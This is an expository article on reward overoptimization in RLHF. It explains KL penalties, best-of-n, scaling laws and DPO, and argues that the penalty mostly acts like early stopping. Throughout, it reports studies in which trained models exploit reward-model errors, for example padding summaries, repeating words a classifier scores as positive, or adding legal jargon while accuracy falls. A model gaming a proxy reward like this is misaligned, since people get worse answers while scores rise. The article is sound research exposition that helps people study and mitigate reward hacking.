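# When a KL penalty fails to prevent reward overoptimization

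## Reward models and the KL penalty

Developers usually finish training a language model by rewarding it for good answers. The reward is a number that a computer can calculate quickly, and for open-ended tasks such as summarizing a document or giving advice, it only approximates what people want. Training raises this number whether the answers are improving or merely drifting towards kinds of text that score higher than they should. To limit the harm, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's behaviour departs from that of a trusted starting model. They usually measure this departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity from information theory, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. It often helps, but a model can stay close to its starting point in KL divergence and still become worse at what people want. Researchers have found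 several separate ways this happens.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The KL penalty became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's judgments into a training signal. Two teams at OpenAI established this approach for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) focused on summaries of Reddit posts.

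RLHF normally starts from a language model that already imitates good examples. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a model a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The starting model is called the reference policy.

People first compare answers. Labelers working for Stiennon and colleagues read a post and two summaries and picked the better summary, making about 64,000 such choices in total. Comparisons are easier to make consistently than marks out of ten, but they are still noisy. On a sample of the task, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

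The comparisons then serve to train a reward model, which is a language model whose output layer produces a single number instead of text. Training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. With equal scores, a labeler is equally likely to prefer either response. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

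In the last step, the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model scores far more answers than people could label. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels per task, while the policy produced two million answers during training. In the summarization experiments, labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples.

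The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. True utility is what people actually want from the output, but it is expensive to measure at scale, so experimenters often use a stand-in. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human labelers, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. The large model's score is the gold reward. Experimenters can measure exactly how far a proxy diverges from it, but they have to assume that a reward model imitating another reward model makes errors similar to those of one imitating people.

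### Where reward models go wrong

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. Stiennon and colleagues attributed this to the model's limited capacity and the narrow range of summaries in its training comparisons. The model makes some errors even within that range. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, human judges preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, while the largest reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time. A length bias of that size does little harm while all the summaries have similar lengths, but optimizing against the reward model can lead the policy to pad its summaries.

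*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains the problem statistically. With unlimited comparisons between the reference policy's answers, standard training would give the reward model the best approximation to human preferences it could achieve on those answers. But unless the model could reproduce human preferences exactly, different parameters would generally fit the partly trained policy's answers better, and standard training would not find them. The original comparisons can in principle reveal these parameters if training gives more weight to comparisons whose answers the current policy has become more likely to write. In a small simulation with a known true reward, the learned reward ranked pairs of actions accurately at first but quickly lost accuracy as the policy changed. The true reward rose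 for a while and then fell.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the drop in a reward model's accuracy from the labelled answers to the optimized policy's answers. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the original source cannot detect this gap, because those comparisons contain the same kinds of answer as the training data.

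*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a recipe for training reasoning models, also reports that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, and that larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers better. A KL penalty offers no protection against unfamiliar prompts, because it limits how much the answers to a prompt change and does not affect which prompts the developers choose.

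### KL divergence and the penalized objective

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy π and a reference policy π_ref, answering a given prompt, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the log of how much likelier each answer has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

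Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: A, a thin but accurate summary; B, a full and accurate one; and C, a summary padded with repetition. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a new policy gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Answer A contributes 0.2 × log(0.4) = −0.18 to the KL divergence, answer B contributes nothing because its probability has not changed, and answer C contributes 0.4 × log(4) = 0.55. The total is 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.32, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one.

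Because the formula measures KL divergence from the new policy to the reference, it heavily penalizes making rare answers common. A policy that always answered C would have a KL divergence of log(10), or 2.3 nats. A policy that always gave an answer the reference policy had a one-in-a-million chance of giving would have a divergence of 13.8 nats.

RLHF with a KL penalty maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

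where r is the proxy reward, E[r(y)] its average over the policy's answers, and β, the coefficient, sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so the training program estimates the penalty from samples. It deducts β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] from the score of each answer that the policy writes, and these deductions average out to β times the KL divergence.

The objective has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

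π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The policy π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z, the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambert gives a short derivation in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. Rearranging the objective gives β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the single best policy.

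Suppose the reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, while their true utilities are 0, 1 and 0. The model is right about A and B but badly overrates C, the padded answer. The tilted policy then changes with β as follows.

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average proxy reward | Average true utility | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
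| 2 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.03 | 2.14 |

With a strong penalty, true utility rises modestly, because probability at first moves mostly away from A, the answer with the lowest proxy reward and the lowest true utility. As the penalty weakens, probability moves from B to C, and true utility falls below its starting value while proxy reward keeps rising.

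Perfect training would reach the tilted policy, but real training may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues compared trained policies with the estimated optimum at the same KL divergence. They found a significant gap in reward after two million answers, but longer training largely closed it.

### Penalties, budgets and the limit on each update

A developer can fix the coefficient β and accept whatever KL divergence results, or fix a KL budget, which caps the divergence, and let the coefficient adjust. The two methods are interchangeable for the exact optimum. In the table, for example, a budget of 0.26 nats selects the same policy as a coefficient of 1. This equivalence requires Z to be finite, but Z can be infinite when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are unusually common.

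Ziegler and colleagues noticed that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per adjustment. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a set of slides that accompanies the textbook, later practice mostly returned to a small fixed coefficient.

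PPO also clips its policy updates, a limit that is easy to mistake for the KL penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how PPO changes the policy in many small updates and clips each one to keep the new probabilities near those of the policy just before it. The KL penalty instead normally compares the policy with a reference policy that stays fixed throughout training. Clipping therefore limits the speed of change but not the total, since many small steps can take the policy far from where it started. It does indirectly slow the growth of KL divergence from the reference policy, as Gao and colleagues point out, so a run with β set to zero is still partly restrained.

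### Best-of-n

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model involves no further training at all. Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The procedure amounts to a new policy, one that favours high-scoring answers more strongly as n grows. Researchers like it as a test case because it has one setting and, by the usual formula, a KL divergence that they can calculate in advance:

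KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling can be derived by ranking all possible answers by proxy reward and giving each a position u between 0 and 1. A single draw from the reference policy is uniformly distributed on that scale. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log of the ratio between the two densities is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The average of log u over the highest draws is −1/n, which makes the KL divergence log n − (n − 1)/n.

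The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Because of the logarithm, KL grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues reached only about 10 nats at n = 60,000, the largest value they used.

Stiennon and colleagues stated the formula in a footnote, and later papers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, the selected policy approaches always returning the better answer, so its KL divergence from the original policy never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. In the three-answer example above, the true KL divergence at n = 1,000 is 2.3 nats, compared with 5.91 from the formula. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely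 to turn up twice among the n draws, which is usually the case for long free-form answers but may not be for short factual ones.

The same KL divergence can also reflect different amounts of optimization in different methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that policies trained with PPO had a higher KL divergence from the reference policy than best-of-n policies with the same average reward, although labelers judged the two about equally good.

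### What the penalty is for

Ackermann and colleagues describe the penalty's main purpose as keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate. The penalty also preserves variety, because a policy that collapsed onto one answer would incur a large KL divergence. It also preserves fluency and other abilities of the starting model that the reward model may not measure.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without a KL penalty to maximize the output of a classifier for positive sentiment. The model responded to different story openings with the same string of words, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a separate bonus for variety did not make the text coherent.

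A coding error in the same project exposed a limit of the KL penalty. The error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact. Because labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, the model soon produced only explicit text, whatever the prompt. Staying close to the reference policy kept the text fluent but did not keep its content acceptable.

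Whether developers use the KL penalty now varies with the source of the reward. Lambert describes it as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026, but many recipes for training reasoning models and software agents omit it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Such training relies heavily on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by running a unit test or checking an answer. Lambert considers these rewards much less prone to exploitation than reward models.

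### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. The bottom rows of the table above show a small example. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a full-scale one, in which the reward came from rubrics, lists of criteria for grading an answer. On medical questions outside the training set, proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score went on to reach 72%, but by step 600 the gold score had fallen below its peak. The term "reward hacking" overlaps with overoptimization but refers to the behaviour of exploiting errors in the proxy to earn high reward.

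Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, scored by the same measure. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, stresses that an overoptimized model has really improved at its objective, and the gain in proxy reward can hold up on prompts outside the training data. Because the problem is in the reward model, testing on new prompts with that same reward model will not reveal it.

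The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A KL penalty is meant to prevent overoptimization, so it should be judged by gold reward or true utility, not by how low it keeps the KL divergence. It has clearly failed if the policy stays close to the reference policy and earns a high proxy reward but is no better than before. It can also fail less visibly, if penalized training reaches no higher gold reward at a given KL divergence than unpenalized training stopped at the same divergence. In that case, the penalty has limited the damage only by limiting the training, as early stopping would.

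## How true reward rises and falls with distance from the starting model

A fair test of the KL penalty needs a baseline showing the gold reward a policy reaches at each KL divergence when trained without the penalty. Gao and colleagues measured this curve in October 2022, and most later work on overoptimization builds on their result. Gold reward rises with distance from the reference policy, then peaks and falls. A formula with two constants describes the curve well enough to predict parts of it.

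### The 2022 experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. A policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the team always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, held back 10,000 for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy using best-of-n and PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except for a few that tested the penalty itself. The team set the reference policy's average reward to zero and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

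One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the top one was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the top one described a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55. Scores for single prompts are often this erratic, and a smooth curve appears only when they are averaged over many prompts.

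### Two formulas for the curve

KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues expressed their results in terms of its square root, d. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward over the reference policy is

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and each proxy. This β is not the penalty coefficient. Broadly, α controls the early growth in true reward, and β controls the loss that builds up with distance.

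The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. A fit to the early part of each curve extrapolated well to the later part, but the team had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

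Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero only at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, so the decline is more gradual.

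Suppose, purely for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n.

| KL (nats) | d | n (approximate) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0 |

The gain in true reward peaks at 4 nats from the starting model, and choosing among 22,000 answers yields no more gain than choosing among six. The last row is an extrapolation far beyond the largest n in the experiment.

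The values of n come from the usual formula for KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, which can overstate the true value. Beirami and colleagues proved that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the true divergence at n = 147 is within 0.05 nats of 4.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the decline in true reward. In the best-of-n experiments, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a single value of α fit every reward model size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. In the formula above, a lower β makes true reward peak higher and farther from the starting model.

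More comparisons also helped, though the constants followed no clear pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training for four passes over the same data instead of one left it unchanged.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which compared only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and had less to gain. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical.

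The largest difference was between optimization methods. Reinforcement learning produced the same rise or fall in gold reward at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while that of unpenalized PPO grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A policy can pick up habits that increase the divergence without changing the reward model's score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour greatly while adding little KL. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead of KL, although PPO reached a higher peak. A KL budget that suits one method may therefore be far too loose or too tight for another.

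Developers can also retrain the reward model during optimization, using new comparisons between the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same after each retraining and that the distances d add up. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, each contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining thus adds β · d · log k to the gold reward. Maximizing the new formula over d puts the peak k times as far from the starting model and makes it k times as high. That improvement is implausibly large for large k, and the team expected the formula to break down once each round became too short, but they did not test it.

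### Why gains grow with the square root of KL divergence

In these experiments, proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. An information-theoretic limit on proxy reward is also roughly proportional to d. It follows from the tilted policy, which is the exact optimum of the penalized objective.

Write t for one divided by the penalty coefficient. No policy can do better on the penalized objective than the tilted policy, whose value is (log Z)/t. Here Z is the average of exp(t · r) over the reference policy's answers. For any policy, therefore,

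average reward − KL/t ≤ (log Z)/t

If the reference policy's rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then log Z = tμ + t²σ²/2. Substituting this and subtracting μ from both sides gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The inequality holds for every positive t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2 · KL)/σ. The result is

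gain ≤ σ√(2 · KL)

A KL budget of 2 nats allows a gain in reward of at most two standard deviations, and a gain of four standard deviations requires 8 nats. The tilted policy reaches this limit exactly when rewards are Gaussian.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same limit for all rewards whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. This limit depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy, so no training algorithm can exceed it. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to the KL divergence, and with truly heavy tails there is no limit.

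The same result caps losses as well as gains, which shows where the 2022 formulas must fail if gold reward is light-tailed. Close to the reference policy, the reinforcement learning formula is too steep because its slope in d becomes infinite at zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this problem but kept the formula because one alternative extrapolated much worse and another needed an extra constant. Far from the reference policy, both formulas predict losses that grow faster than d, which this cap rules out. The formulas are best treated as descriptions of the range the experiments covered.

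The square-root limit restricts the size of a change in gold reward but not its direction, so it does not explain why gold reward falls. Ordinary noise in the proxy does not explain the fall either. If the proxy equals gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for high proxy reward raises both gold reward and noise, in proportion to their variances. Gold reward therefore rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it never falls. With equal variances, for example, it rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy reward.

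Gao and colleagues mainly attributed the reversal to the reward model's unreliability on answers unlike its training data, such as unusually long ones. Mroueh formalized a similar idea by assuming that the proxy increasingly overestimates gold reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. The upper bound on gold reward is then a square-root term minus a term proportional to a KL divergence, much like the best-of-n formula. However, the downward term comes from the assumption, so the theorem does not show that real reward models behave this way.

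### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the tilted-policy formula in reverse. Any policy is the exact optimum for some reward, and we can calculate that reward from how much more likely the policy makes each answer than the starting model does. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it fits the comparisons.

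Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether direct alignment methods avoid overoptimization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven penalty coefficients for each. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

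Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, the models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then deteriorated as they moved further from the reference policy. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than any exact equation for it.

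Model size had a clear effect. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference policy and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This differs from the 2022 result, probably because in DPO the same network acts as both policy and reward model, so a larger network improves both.

Rafailov and colleagues traced the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose one labeler prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and no comparison includes C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probabilities, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The loss is the same whether A and B each have a probability of one half or both are close to zero and C has nearly all the probability. They also found that, among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons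 did not predict the win rate, so developers could not use it to decide when to stop training.

### Other possible shapes

True reward need not rise before it falls. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) examined how true reward can change as a method such as best-of-n selects increasingly strongly for proxy reward. They ranked the reference policy's answers by proxy reward and identified four cases based on how true reward varies along the ranking.

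| Curve as selection strengthens | Typical pattern of true reward, from lowest- to highest-scored answers |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises over most of the range, then falls near the top |
| "Reward grokking" (a fall, then a rise) | Falls over most of the range, then rises near the top |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout |

In one simulation, proxy and true reward agreed except among the highest-scored answers, where true reward fell as proxy reward rose. Even a small region of disagreement matters there, because strong selection draws almost entirely from the top. If the region covers the top 5% of answers, best-of-5 picks from it 23% of the time and best-of-50 picks from it 92% of the time. When proxy and true reward disagreed only in that top 5%, a softer rule that sometimes passed over the highest-scored answer achieved about 10% more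 true reward than best-of-n, starting at around n = 50.

The four cases cover every possibility only if true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues stated their theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For example, suppose an answer at position u in the ranking, from 0 to 1, has true reward 0.088u − 0.087u⁵ + 0.04u²⁵. True reward rises at both ends of the ranking, which their classification counts as steady improvement. Yet under best-of-n, average true reward rises until n = 3, falls until n = 20, and then rises again, eventually passing its first peak.

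HedgeTune, a proposed remedy, looks for the n at which true reward stops rising. It requires a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, and it assumes that there is only one such point. HedgeTune located the peak in the simulations. The experiments with trained reward models instead used an ordinary search over the possible values to find settings that avoided the decline.

A reinforcement learning run on legal questions, reported in *Better Call Reward* (2026), resembles the immediate-decline case. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. By the end of the 476-step run, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had also become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence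 was below 0.01 at all three early checkpoints, but these values may not be comparable with those in the 2022 curves, which are in nats.

### Matching the KL budget to the amount of data

The 2022 experiment left open how the best KL budget depends on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) addressed this question in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that any amount of selection achieved.

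This peak gain grew approximately with √(log M), so each tenfold increase in data brought a slightly smaller improvement than the last. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between reward models, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained only 57.1%. With noisy labels, log M fit the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M). The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they have similar shapes over this range of M. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but could not distinguish between the formulas for the smallest one.

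A simple theoretical model explains why the gain grows so slowly. Suppose each possible answer has an independent Gaussian reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of those may be relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of about 2pM candidates. The expected maximum of that many Gaussian draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Combining this with the KL limit gives, for a budget of K nats,

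gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the budget in proportion to log(pM), because a much smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused and a much larger one adds no benefit. If the constant of proportionality is one, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. The rule does not give a starting value, because the team did not measure p, which describes how well comparisons carry over between prompts. The experiments also depart from the theory's assumptions, since gold scores were visibly skewed on all four prompts whose distributions the team examined.

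The theory also predicts that gold reward levels off without declining. Its proxy is the expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so its estimates are correct on average whichever answer the policy chooses, and optimizing it too hard only wastes effort. The falling curves of 2022 show that trained reward models lack this property, so a real policy may start to get worse well before it reaches the recommended budget.

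## Why the KL penalty acts like early stopping

A KL penalty can improve a training run in two ways. It can stop the policy at a good point on the curve of gold reward against KL divergence that unpenalized training would follow anyway, or it can raise the gold reward–KL frontier, which is the highest gold reward that a training method reaches at each KL divergence. Suppose an unpenalized run peaks at a gold reward of 0.8 at 25 nats and falls to 0.7 at 49 nats. A penalized run that settles at 25 nats with a gold reward of 0.8 has stopped at the peak, while one that reaches 0.9 at 25 nats has raised the frontier.

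A developer needs a penalty only to reach the higher frontier. They can find the right stopping place by saving copies of the model during unpenalized training and keeping the best one, which is called early stopping.

### The 2022 penalty experiment

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty coefficients, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on the KL divergence that the policy had reached. With weak penalties, the divergence kept growing throughout training. With stronger ones, both the divergence and gold reward levelled off. The penalty limited the divergence without measurably raising gold reward at a given divergence, so the team compared its effect to early stopping.

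At a given KL divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy reward than unpenalized runs but no higher gold reward, so the gap between the two scores was wider. A developer who watched only the proxy would have thought the penalized policy was better than an unpenalized one at the same KL. Because of this wider gap, the team used no penalty in its other PPO runs.

The result comes from one policy size and one reward model size, with mostly default PPO settings. Gao and colleagues warned that it could be particularly sensitive to those settings. They also could not explain why PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did.

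*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding to help explain why recent training recipes omit the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. The paper proposes penalizing the size of the training gradient instead of using the KL penalty.

### The path of an idealized training run

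A simplified model of training shows how a penalty could have no effect beyond stopping early. Suppose each training step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(ε · r), where r is the answer's proxy reward and ε is a small number, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After k steps without a penalty, the policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(kε · r(y)) / Z

This is the tilted policy for a coefficient of 1/(kε). An unpenalized run therefore passes through the optimum for every penalty in turn, from strongest to weakest. With ε = 0.01, it reaches the optimum for a coefficient of 1 after 100 steps and for a coefficient of 0.2 after 500.

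Adding a KL penalty keeps the policy on the same path. Each step now uses r − β · log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward r. For small steps, the policy after total training time t = kε is still π_ref · exp(s · r)/Z, but s is now (1 − e^(−βt))/β instead of t. At first s grows almost as fast as t, and then it levels off at 1/β. The penalized run therefore converges to the policy that the unpenalized run passes through at t = 1/β.

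In the three-answer example from the first section, where the reward model overrates a padded summary, the reference policy's true utility was 0.40.

| Training time t | True utility without a penalty | True utility with a coefficient of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

At time 5 the penalized policy is better than the unpenalized one, but only as good as the unpenalized policy was at time 1. A developer could have done as well without the penalty by saving that earlier copy. Comparing runs of equal length therefore cannot show whether a penalty raises the frontier. That requires comparing policies at equal KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did.

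Real PPO follows this path only roughly. In the idealized model, both proxy and gold reward depend only on KL divergence, but that did not hold in the 2022 experiment, probably because a penalty discourages behaviors that add KL divergence without changing the proxy reward. More of the remaining divergence then goes towards raising that reward.

The model also doesn't explain the puzzle about PPO's update limit. The multiplicative step above maximizes average proxy reward minus 1/ε times the KL divergence from the previous policy. Limiting each update and penalizing the total divergence should therefore move the policy along the same path, and any difference between them must come from features of PPO that the model leaves out.

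### Errors and merits receive the same weight

Because the tilted policy maximizes the penalized objective, no other policy earns more proxy reward at the same KL divergence. A penalty therefore makes training more efficient at earning proxy reward for each nat of divergence. But proxy reward is the sum of true utility V and error X, and the tilted policy multiplies an answer's reference probability by

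exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

One point of error makes an answer more likely by exactly the same factor as one point of true utility.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of reward hacking in image generators, write the result as a ratio between any two outputs:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their proxy scores differ by 1, then with β = 0.2 the higher-scoring answer ends up e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. The factor is the same whether that answer is better or contains padding that the reward model overrates. Raising β to 1 reduces the factor to about 2.7 in both cases, so it also weakens the preference for good answers.

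The problem is also visible in a single training step. Common algorithms score several answers to the same prompt, then make those above the average more likely and those below it less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) traces much reward hacking to cases where the reward model puts an answer on the wrong side of this average, so that training reinforces a bad answer. A KL penalty does not correct this error at the start, because it deducts nothing from an answer's score until the answer's probability changes. If a bad answer scores one point higher than the others and β is 0.2, the penalty offsets the difference only once the answer has become 148 times more likely relative to them than it was at the start.

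The penalty can also hold back improvements. When two outputs have equal proxy scores, the tilted policy keeps them in the reference policy's proportions. He et al. point out that a good output that starts out rare therefore stays rare relative to a common one with the same score. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports such a case in training on checkable tasks, where the reward accepted both correct answers and hacks. In one setting, training without a strong penalty reduced the share of hacks. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

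A weak KL penalty may not even preserve variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that with weak regularization, the optimal policy tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region, whichever algorithm finds it. For example, if two answers are equally likely under the reference policy but one has a reward 0.2 higher, the optimal policy with β = 0.05 produces that answer e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the other.

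Equal weighting explains why a penalty need not raise the frontier, but not why the gain in gold reward was too small to measure. With independent Gaussian noise, part of the extra proxy reward would have been real, but in the 2022 experiment practically all of it was error. The reward model was probably already unreliable on these policies' answers, so more efficient optimization mostly exploited more of its errors.

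### A repetition with language-model judges

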